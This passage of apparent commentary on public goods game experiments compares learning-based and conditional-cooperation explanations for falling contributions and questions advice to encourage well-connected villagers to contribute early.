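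In the standard game, people who learn which choice earns them the most eventually stop contributing, however much they contributed at first, but this can take longer than an experiment lasts. If contributions fell at the Lausanne rate of 3.6 percentage points per round, the group that started at 80 per cent would be at 48 per cent in the tenth round and the other group at 8 per cent. The groups would seem to be heading for different outcomes, although contributions in both were falling towards zero.

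Papamichalis and colleagues advise, based on their results, encouraging well-connected villagers to contribute early. They did not test this, and the measured link with friendship was small, at 0.03 lempiras per round for each additional friend. The effect would also depend on which of the two explanations is right. Early contributions could have a lasting effect among people who match others' contributions, but among learners they would only delay the decline, unless the return on contributions rose with the number of contributors.

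With such payoff feedback, learners could settle on contributing everything without seeing what others do, because contributing would earn them more than withholding once enough others contributed. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that games like this may be more common in daily life than the standard public goods game. If so, participants who match others' contributions in the laboratory may be using a rule that earns them more outside it.
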